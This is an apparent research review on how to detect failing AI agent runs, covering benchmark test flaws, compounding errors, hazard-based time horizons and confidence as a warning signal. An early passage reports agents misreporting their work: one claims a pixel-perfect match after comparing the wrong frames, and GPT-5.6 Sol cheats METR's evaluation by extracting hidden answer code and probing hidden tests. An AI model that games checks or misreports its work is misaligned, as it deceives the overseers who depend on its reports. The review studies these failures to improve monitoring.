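Benchmarks make external checks look easier than they are. In *ComponentBench* (2026), each interface task has a program that tests whether the agent committed the right result, for example by pressing "Save". Whoever wrote that program already knew the correct answer. A company that asks an agent for a market forecast or a contract summary has no such program. StateAct's gate doesn't need a program written for each task, but its 68 wrong passes show how much a general check can miss.

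An agent can write its own tests, but the tests reflect the same understanding of the task as its code. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents build features in stages and compared their tests with hidden ones. When an agent's own final test passed, the code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, this rate was 24.5%. Among attempts at the same stage, code that passed the agent's own test did only slightly better on the hidden tests than code that failed it (52.9% compared with 47.9%).

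Several studies suggest reasons for this:

- Tests that agents write to reproduce a reported bug triggered it only about 40% of the time, according to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025).
- In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), agents' tests exercised more of their new code than existing tests did in only 35.9% of Java and 22.5% of Python submissions that included tests.
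- *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents more often add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, so their tests may miss failures in how the real components interact.

Even a good test can check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had put the work on a different branch from the one the pull request tracked.

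Other agents misread or change the check. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a fix to an interactive plot with a script that opened a window and printed only a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem was resolved and that the output was "just an example". The planning agent then accepted the fix as tested. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes an agent that had to match a hardware design's images to those of its own model. It reached a difference of zero by comparing different frames and reported a pixel-perfect match. A monitor therefore needs a record of what the check ran, as well as the agent's report.

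### Faulty and gamed checks

Tests that experts have reviewed can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

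In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not mention. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

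The audited problems were unusually hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16.4% of the 500. Several of the predictors and probes in earlier sections learned from these test results. Their training data may therefore include correct patches labelled as failures, and a monitor could score well by recognising problems with faulty tests.

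A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so some patches that Kaddour and colleagues counted as failures may have been correct. This probably doesn't explain all the overconfidence. If 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and each had a correct patch marked as a failure, the success rates would rise to at most 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%.

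An agent can also pass a check without doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts.

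| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A trigger that relied only on passing tests would count the cheating runs as successes and would not alert anyone.

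One defence is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. *ComponentBench* hides the target values from the agent and displays a success banner only after the agent reaches the correct state. This is harder in a live run, where the agent may receive a check's result many times. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Sending the results only to a person would prevent this, but the agent would lose the feedback it needs to correct honest mistakes.

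## Do errors in agent runs actually compound?

An external check can show that a run failed, but not whether one mistake led to the next. People usually argue that errors compound by calculating that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes five steps without an error only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Like the 50-step example in the first section, this calculation assumes that steps are independent, so it can't be evidence that one error leads to others.

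Three hypotheses are compatible with the 59% figure:

- Under a constant chance, an error has no effect on the chance of later errors.
- Under a rising chance, the first error makes later errors more likely, which is compounding.
- Under recovery, the agent repairs some of its errors before they ruin the run.

The table applies them to five-step runs.

| Assumption | Runs with no error | Average errors per run | Runs that end with no unrepaired error |
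|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an error at every step, no repairs | 59% | 0.50 | 59% |
| 10% until the first error, 30% afterwards, no repairs | 59% | 0.68 | 59% |
| 10% at every step, and each later step has a 50% chance of repairing an earlier error | 59% | 0.50 | 82% |

The share of runs with no error is always 59%, because the hypotheses differ only in what happens after the first error.

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) used compounding errors to explain why agents did badly on 20 tasks that involved querying the structure of Java programs. With Qwen 2.5 72B, an agent that called tools in a loop gave the right result in 25.0% of attempts. When the same model only filled in a fixed form, which ordinary code turned into a query, it was right in 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan calculated that 90% accuracy per step would give a success rate of about 59%.

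However, the study did not measure accuracy per step, and 59% is far above the agent's 25%. Five independent steps would produce 25% only if each were about 76% accurate. The study also points to other causes. In 8 of 60 attempts, the agent used all ten allowed steps without answering, and it sometimes garbled a correct tool result in its final answer. Two smaller models took only about three steps on average and were right even less often, in 15% of attempts. Narasimhan describes the compounding hypothesis as "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

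### Departures from the usual path

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for compounding in runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tool-use tasks three times. Lee studied 515 pairs of model and task in which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Within a pair, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference in outcome.

For each task, Lee defined the "canonical path" as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by the same model family as the run being scored. A run's adherence is the number of tools in both its set and the canonical set, divided by the number in either. If the canonical tools are search, read, write and submit, a run that uses search, read and delete has an adherence of 2/5, or 0.4.

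Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same pair. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too than after a canonical call. The baseline rate was 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and accounts for some runs using such tools more often than others.

This clustering is weak evidence of compounding errors because a departure may not be an error. An agent that takes a valid alternative route, such as using a website instead of a direct data connection, may make several unusual calls in a row. The clustering was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points).

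Lee also claims that departures cause failure, because the runs in a pair differ only in their random sampling. But sampling affects everything the agent writes, so an agent that happens to misread the task may choose unusual tools and also fail, even if the tools did no harm. Lee concedes that the design cannot rule out such a common cause. Failure could also lead to departures, since an agent in trouble may try unusual tools, and one that gives up early never reaches the last canonical ones. The timing fits this explanation, because the gap in adherence was indistinguishable from zero for the first half of the run and largest at the end.

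Runs that departed from the path earlier did not fail more often. Lee takes this as evidence against the idea that a single early mistake decides the outcome. It is also some evidence against compounding, because an early departure has more time to cause others. However, adherence is based only on the names of the tools used, so it would miss a mistake such as opening the wrong file with the right tool.

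### Early errors, late symptoms and recovery

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined what agents did at each step. They collected 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, using three harnesses and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every failed run.

Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error, the one that determined the failure, came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of failure came at a median of about step 16.

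In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a code repository, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, 21 steps after the mistake. The later steps may have contained no new errors, but each one added to the work done in the wrong place. The effects of an error can compound in this way even if the chance of further errors stays the same.

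Early errors don't show that the chance of an error changes during a run. Suppose every run needs 27 steps, and each step has a 3.9% chance of a fatal mistake. About 66% of runs then fail, as they did in this study, and the median fatal mistake comes at step 10. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would move the median earlier. Hindsight may also affect the labels, because the annotators chose each run's decisive error knowing that the run had failed.

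Early errors are also hard to locate. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports that its automated tool for finding the earliest decisive error was 19% to 26% accurate for errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% accurate for errors near the middle. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success from different points in a failed run. Among 12 of its coding runs, it labels the loss of that chance a "cliff" in six and "erosion" in the other six, so a single decisive error may not describe every failure.

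The quadratic bound in the section on unfamiliar states assumes that an agent never recovers. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). While recovery was still possible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. These figures don't give the chance of recovering from an error, which would require counting every error in both groups.

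### The half-life argument

Another approach uses only the data behind METR's time horizons, which record how long each task takes people and whether the agent succeeded. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of work if it has not failed yet. The minutes are human minutes, not the agent's own running time. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

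S(t) = 2^(−t/H),

where H is the agent's half-life and equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, and suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The table compares the prediction with METR's figures. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from Ord's paper, and the GPT-5 figures come from a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

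| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 16 hours | At most 0.19 |

All three ratios are below 0.322. A rising hazard, meaning that agents fail at a faster rate as tasks go on, would put them above 0.322. When the risk is low at first and then climbs, success rates stay high for a while and then drop steeply, so the two horizons lie close together. With the common formula S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale, the ratio is 0.322^(1/k). A rising hazard with k = 2 gives 0.57, and a falling hazard with k = 0.6 gives 0.15.

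Ord changed his view for this reason. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted a new analysis in which k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. He noted that the choice of curve matters most for work that must be reliable. This formula predicts a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data cannot show which is right.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

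A low ratio can also appear when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours. The agent's 50% horizon is then 3.7 hours and its 80% horizon is 0.7 hours, a ratio of 0.19. Among longer tasks, the agent fails mostly on the hard ones, so its remaining successes come from easy tasks and the average hazard seems to fall. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

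METR's data contain such a mixture. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Among tasks that take people the same time, difficulty for models varies even more between fields. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR put the horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, partly because of models' poor perception.

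Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that when the ratio is a quarter or less, a horizon curve with METR's shape can come from a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, given a suitable mixture of difficulties. Such a curve therefore can't, by itself, establish which kind of hazard produced it.

Repeated runs can help distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds. This holds for any mixture of difficulties that is the same at both lengths. If the hazard rises during a task, the single run with the same chance of success as the pair is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer.

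When Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's run-level data, no model's interval in the main analyses indicated a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, all five frontier models showed a rising hazard. In the newer release, nine of ten frontier models showed one in the basic analysis, but none did when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent. Even a reliable finding of rising hazard might not mean that errors compound, since longer tasks could be disproportionately harder for agents.

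### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

If the hazard were constant, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would imply a 50% horizon of about 9.6 hours, not 16 or more. But METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its January 2026 post on Time Horizon 1.1, METR explains that its task suite has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do. With few failures on long tasks, the estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

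METR's time-horizon estimates are sensitive to the method. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more depending on how METR treated cheating.

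Newer evaluations have not solved the problem. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 tested capabilities on five tasks, too few to fit such a curve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks its research staff give them that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, according to a Russian news report of the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so the second figure should be about 21%. However, the staff choose which tasks to delegate and may delegate only the long tasks that suit agents.

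### An experiment with inserted errors

A direct test of compounding would insert an error into some runs and compare them with otherwise identical ones:

1. Run an agent to a chosen step and save both its history and its environment.
2. Make three copies. Leave one unchanged, insert an error into another, and insert an unusual but harmless action into the third.
3. Continue each copy many times with the same model.
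4. Have people who don't know which copy a run came from count the new errors at each later step, leaving out steps that merely follow from the inserted error.

If errors compound, new errors should be more frequent after the inserted error than in the unchanged copy. If the chance of error is constant, the rates should be equal. If agents recover, they should often repair the inserted error, and any rise in the error rate should fade afterwards. The harmless action tests whether an unusual history alone causes more errors. Researchers could also test the two accounts of failure separately by comparing a strange state that the history describes correctly with an ordinary-looking history that contains a false belief.

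Suppose the normal rate of new errors is 5% per step and an earlier error doubles it. If the steps were independent, detecting the difference would take about 430 later steps in each group, or 22 runs with 20 later steps each. But errors within a run may be correlated, as Lin and colleagues found in ALFWorld, so the experiment would need more runs.

Lee proposes a related experiment that splits runs three-quarters of the way through and steers one branch back to the canonical tools. It would test whether correcting departures from those tools helps, but not whether one error makes further errors more likely. Ruiqi Zhao suggests inserting errors into tasks that agents attempt at several lengths, which would also separate compounding from differences in difficulty.

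The inserted error should be one that the same model made from the same point in another run. The models Tsui tested rarely caught their own natural errors, even when the errors appeared in a user's message, so an artificial error might be easier to notice and make recovery look more common than it is.

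## Does an agent's uncertainty rise when a run goes wrong?

An agent's uncertainty can warn that a run has gone wrong only if it rises once that happens. The unfamiliar-states account predicts this rise, while under the familiar-states account confidence can stay high until the run ends. Distinguishing the two accounts requires an uncertainty score for every prefix of a run, but most of the scores in earlier sections are for complete runs.

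### Early and final confidence in web research

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored each run at many points. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each tried 646 questions eight times, for a total of about 25,800 runs. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search the web and read pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run.

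With each tool call, the agent stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also computed four token-level scores, such as the average surprise of the model's words. For runs with at least 11 steps, they measured how well the scores so far predicted the result at each tenth of the run's length.

At the last step, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 model-benchmark pairs. Halfway through the run, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks.

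| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Kimi K2.6, the largest model, gave the best early signal, but the other four showed no steady trend with size. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the AUROC halfway through a run only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers trained on all five scores never beat stated confidence alone.

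These numbers are a poor warning of failure. Halfway through a run, a monitor that flags confidence below 90% would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it flagged would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, it would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged would be failures.

The models were also overconfident throughout the runs. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

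The wording of the question may explain part of the early weakness. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information. An agent can correctly expect a search to turn up something useful and still be on the way to a wrong answer. They therefore tried two other prompts with Qwen3.5-122B, both asking for the chance that continuing on the current path would lead to the correct answer, and found the same weak start and late rise. An agent that is about to abandon its path could truthfully give a low number and still succeed, so they did not ask directly for the run's chance of success in any of the three prompts.

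### Path switching

Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence predicts so little because agents often change direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidences of 70% and 65%. It then searched for the laureate's headmaster with 60% confidence, and finally combined the two clues with 55% confidence. That last search, its least confident, led it to the right man, Francis L. Bartels.

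To count switches in approach, the researchers searched the runs for 24 text patterns that match phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the patterns against 200 BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 in which people had marked the switches. Nearly every switch the patterns found was real, but the patterns missed about a quarter of the marked switches, so the counts below are probably too low.

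| Benchmark | Runs with at least one switch | Average switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 86.8% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 69.7% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 1.3 |

In the five steps before a run's last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

Hard questions could produce this pattern if they cause more switching and make confidence less informative. Li and colleagues checked this by sorting the BrowseComp questions by how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts succeeded. Confidence became more informative after the last switch in every group, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

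This is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it, because the steps after the last switch are also the steps nearest the end. The agent has gathered the most evidence by then, so its confidence might improve even without switching. Comparing these runs with runs that never switched, at the same distance from the end, would separate the two effects.

A live monitor also cannot use the last switch as a cue, because it cannot tell which switch is last until the run ends. The checkpoints have the same problem, because they are set at fractions of a run, such as the halfway point, and the run's length is unknown until it ends. The AUROC at a fixed step number could be higher or lower than at a fixed fraction, since failed and successful runs may differ in length.

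### Tasks in which actions leave a mark

Searching and reading leave the web as it was, so a research agent can drop a bad idea at little cost. A coding agent's edits remain in place and limit what it can do next. Li and colleagues reasoned that confidence might therefore be more informative earlier in coding runs. They tested three of the models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with these AUROCs for stated confidence:

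| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

All three did better halfway through the Terminal-Bench runs than on the research questions. Agents also switched less often, in 50.0% of runs, with an average of 2.1 switches per run. This is the study's strongest evidence that an agent's confidence can be useful before a run ends.

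But AUROC is already well above chance 20% of the way through a run, and for Qwen3.5-122B it barely changes between 20% and 70%. If confidence fell when a run went wrong, AUROC should rise as more runs go wrong. A model that is less confident on hard tasks from start to finish would produce a flat curve like this one.

A second model may detect trouble earlier than the agent does. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read prefixes of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's risk estimates had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence did better, with 0.93 compared with 0.81. The test covers only one agent on one benchmark.

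Low confidence at the end of a run is still useful in web research, where a failed run wastes only time and tokens, because it can trigger a restart. It comes too late for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a table.

### Confidence at the step where the error occurs

A run's final result doesn't show when the run went wrong. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) located the first error in each run and examined the model's confidence at that point. Four open-weight models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step, without tools. After each step, they gave two numbers: the chance that this step was correct, and the chance that all steps so far were correct (the "on-track" number).

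Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, which left 3,873 solutions. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the reference answer but not the confidences, marked the first wrong step. It had found the exact step in 85 of 100 human-labeled faulty solutions. The analysis covered the 2,017 solutions that contained an error.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
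|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-track number at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Errors at which it fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| AUROC of the on-track number | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| AUROC of the on-track number, comparing steps at the same position | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

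The AUROC here measures how well a score separates the steps before the first error from that error and every step after it. Counting steps did much better than the models' own numbers. This is because a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong under this labelling, so later steps are more often in the "wrong" group. The last row removes this advantage by comparing only steps at the same position, and the on-track number is then close to chance for all four models.

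Theron also compared each error with the same step in correct solutions to the same problem. On average, the on-track number fell by at most 1.2 points more at the errors than at the matching correct steps.

A model's confidence in a single step and its confidence that the solution so far is on track should drift apart as the solution gets longer, because the second covers more steps. But the average difference between them at the first error was less than half a point for every model. Qwen's on-track confidence was also 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences. The models therefore seem to have repeated their confidence in the step instead of estimating whether the solution was on track.

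These results count against a delayed rise in uncertainty, which the unfamiliar-states view allows, as well as an immediate one. The AUROCs also cover all the steps after the error, and the on-track number did not separate those steps from sound ones either.

Theron also considered whether a model becomes less confident at an error and then talks itself out of the doubt. Across 117 drops in confidence of 10 points or more, 53 of them at an error, confidence recovered no faster after an error than after a drop in a correct solution. Most of these drops came from Llama because the other models rarely lowered their confidence scores.

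The study has a narrow scope. Models trained to reason at length may monitor themselves better, and a maths solution receives no outside observations that could contradict it. Theron did not test token probabilities, which might have changed at an error even though the stated numbers did not. It is also unclear whether the models could have found the error in a separate review after writing the step.

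### Tests on agents that use tools

Customer-service agents receive observations from users and databases. The pilot study by Oh and colleagues, which reported AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69 on complete runs of τ²-bench, also plotted uncertainty turn by turn for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The curves for failed and successful runs overlapped throughout. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply late in the failed runs than in the successful ones.

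Each model tried each task only once. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of the 114 telecom tasks, so its telecom curve for failed runs is based on four runs. The retail tasks, where both models failed about half the time, are better evidence.

Oh and colleagues blame the practice of averaging uncertainty over all turns, regardless of what the agent did in each. Asking a customer for a missing order number reduces uncertainty about the task, but changing the database based on a guess does not. They sketch a score that subtracts the information gained from questions and look-ups, but leave developing it to later work.

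Another way to look for unfamiliar states is to measure how improbable the agent's inputs are according to its own model. Oh and colleagues compared the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the simulated customer's messages with those from the model that wrote them, and the two differed markedly. The measure therefore partly reflects differences in style between the two models, so it could rise when nothing has gone wrong. A separate model instructed to predict the next message came closer to the writing model's probabilities in many cases.

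Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three families of uncertainty methods on more models, four open-weight and one closed (gpt-4o-mini). They used the three domains of τ²-bench and the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark.

The results for the token-probability scores depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Of 240 combinations of score, model and benchmark, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that higher confidence went with failure. A version of SAUP's weighting, adapted because the benchmarks lack the labels that SAUP's learned weights need, had an average AUROC of 0.43 on τ²-bench.

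For the second family, the researchers showed the model its own transcript up to the final action and asked whether the run had succeeded. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer "True". The table shows the AUROC.

| Model | BFCL | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
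| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

This worked well on BFCL and badly on the airline tasks. There are only 50 airline tasks, and for four of the models fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome, so those figures could easily move by 0.1 or more.

The third family of methods runs the agent three more times and measures how much the runs agree. Comparing the agent's closing messages, as researchers do with single answers, gave a mean AUROC of 0.60. Comparing the types of action in each run raised it to 0.71, which supports the view that methods for single answers improve once researchers adapt them to agents. The comparison somewhat favours the adapted methods, because it uses the best of four action measures for each model and benchmark but only one message measure.

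Agreement between runs can also be misleading, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time looks certain by this measure. When a language model judged whether two runs had reached the same outcome, its scores had an AUROC of up to 0.87, but only 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks. That agent succeeded on 11% of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another.

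All of these scores require a finished run, and the agreement scores require three more. The adaptation that helped most therefore depends on information that a monitor does not have during the run. Bouchard and Chauhan came closest to a live signal in a smaller test on the airline tasks, where they kept gpt-4o-mini's transcript fixed and resampled only its next action. The best AUROC was 0.59.

### Calibration at every checkpoint

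An agent's confidence could also be accurate early in a run and too high later. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this, the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE). It collects the stated chance of success at several checkpoints in every run, sorts these predictions into bins such as 50% to 60%, and compares each bin with what happened:

TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |success rate in bin m − average stated chance in bin m|, summed over all bins m.

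Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. When checkpoints are pooled, early and late errors can cancel out. Suppose a monitor gives every run a 60% chance of success at step 5, and gives the same estimate to any still going at step 20. Of 100 runs, 50 succeed before step 20, and 20 of the other 50 succeed later.

| Checkpoint | Predictions | Stated chance | Actual success rate | Error |
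|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 100 | 60% | 70% | 10 points too low |
| Step 20 | 50 | 60% | 40% | 20 points too high |
| Both together | 150 | 60% | 60% | None |

The pooled TC-ECE is zero, even though the monitor is badly overconfident about every run still going at step 20. Lin and colleagues therefore also compute the error for each step or band of steps, and report the average and the worst. They require groups that a live monitor can identify, so they rule out fractions of a run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends.

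They tested this on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, and found overconfidence late in the runs that did not show in the pooled figure. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, which is similar to Theron's result on maths problems.

The late error may look larger than it is, because few runs last long enough to reach the late checkpoints and small groups can look miscalibrated by chance. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gives each of ten runs a 50% chance of success, the share that succeed will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average. With 100 runs, the average difference is about 4 points. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated monitor with the same group sizes and found that chance explained most of the apparent gap between the worst group and the pooled figure.

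### What would settle the question

A better test would score runs at fixed step numbers and compare failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model. Researchers should ask the agent for the chance that the run will succeed, allowing for any later change of approach. They would also need to estimate when each failed run went wrong, which they could do by restarting the agent from saved prefixes, as Subhnil and colleagues did with maths solutions. If 12 of 16 restarts from step 8 succeed but only 1 of 16 from step 9, the run probably went wrong at step 9. A fall in confidence by step 12 would be a useful warning, while steady confidence up to step 30 would be consistent with an error in a state that looked familiar.

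Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.6 from chance would take roughly 130 failed and 130 successful runs at each checkpoint, and more if attempts at the same task tend to make the same mistakes. The tasks should include some in which actions have lasting effects, since the Terminal-Bench results suggest that these may differ from web research.

Closed frontier models are harder to test because most of them do not release token probabilities, which is why Li and colleagues used only open-weight models. Oh and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because it was one of the few proprietary models that still provided them, and Bouchard and Chauhan could use gpt-4o-mini because it provided them too. Both models are well behind the current frontier. Outside researchers could test stated confidence on any model, but only the provider could test token probabilities when they are not released.

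## Do failure predictors see the run or only the task?

Most of the AUROCs in earlier sections compare runs of many different tasks. A predictor can do well there by recognising hard tasks, as Monitor Y could in the first section. That would help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but not when to interrupt it. Researchers can separate recognising a hard task from recognising a failing run if the same model attempts the same task several times.

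### Two tasks and twenty runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor never reads the runs and gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the easy bug and 0.9 for the hard one. Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, so there are 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run.

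| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 81 | 81 |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Within each task all the scores tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. A formula connects the two:

A(pooled) = w × A(within) + (1 − w) × A(cross).

Here w is the share of pairs whose runs share both model and task, and A(cross) is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the example, w is 0.18 and A(cross) is 81/82, or 0.988, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

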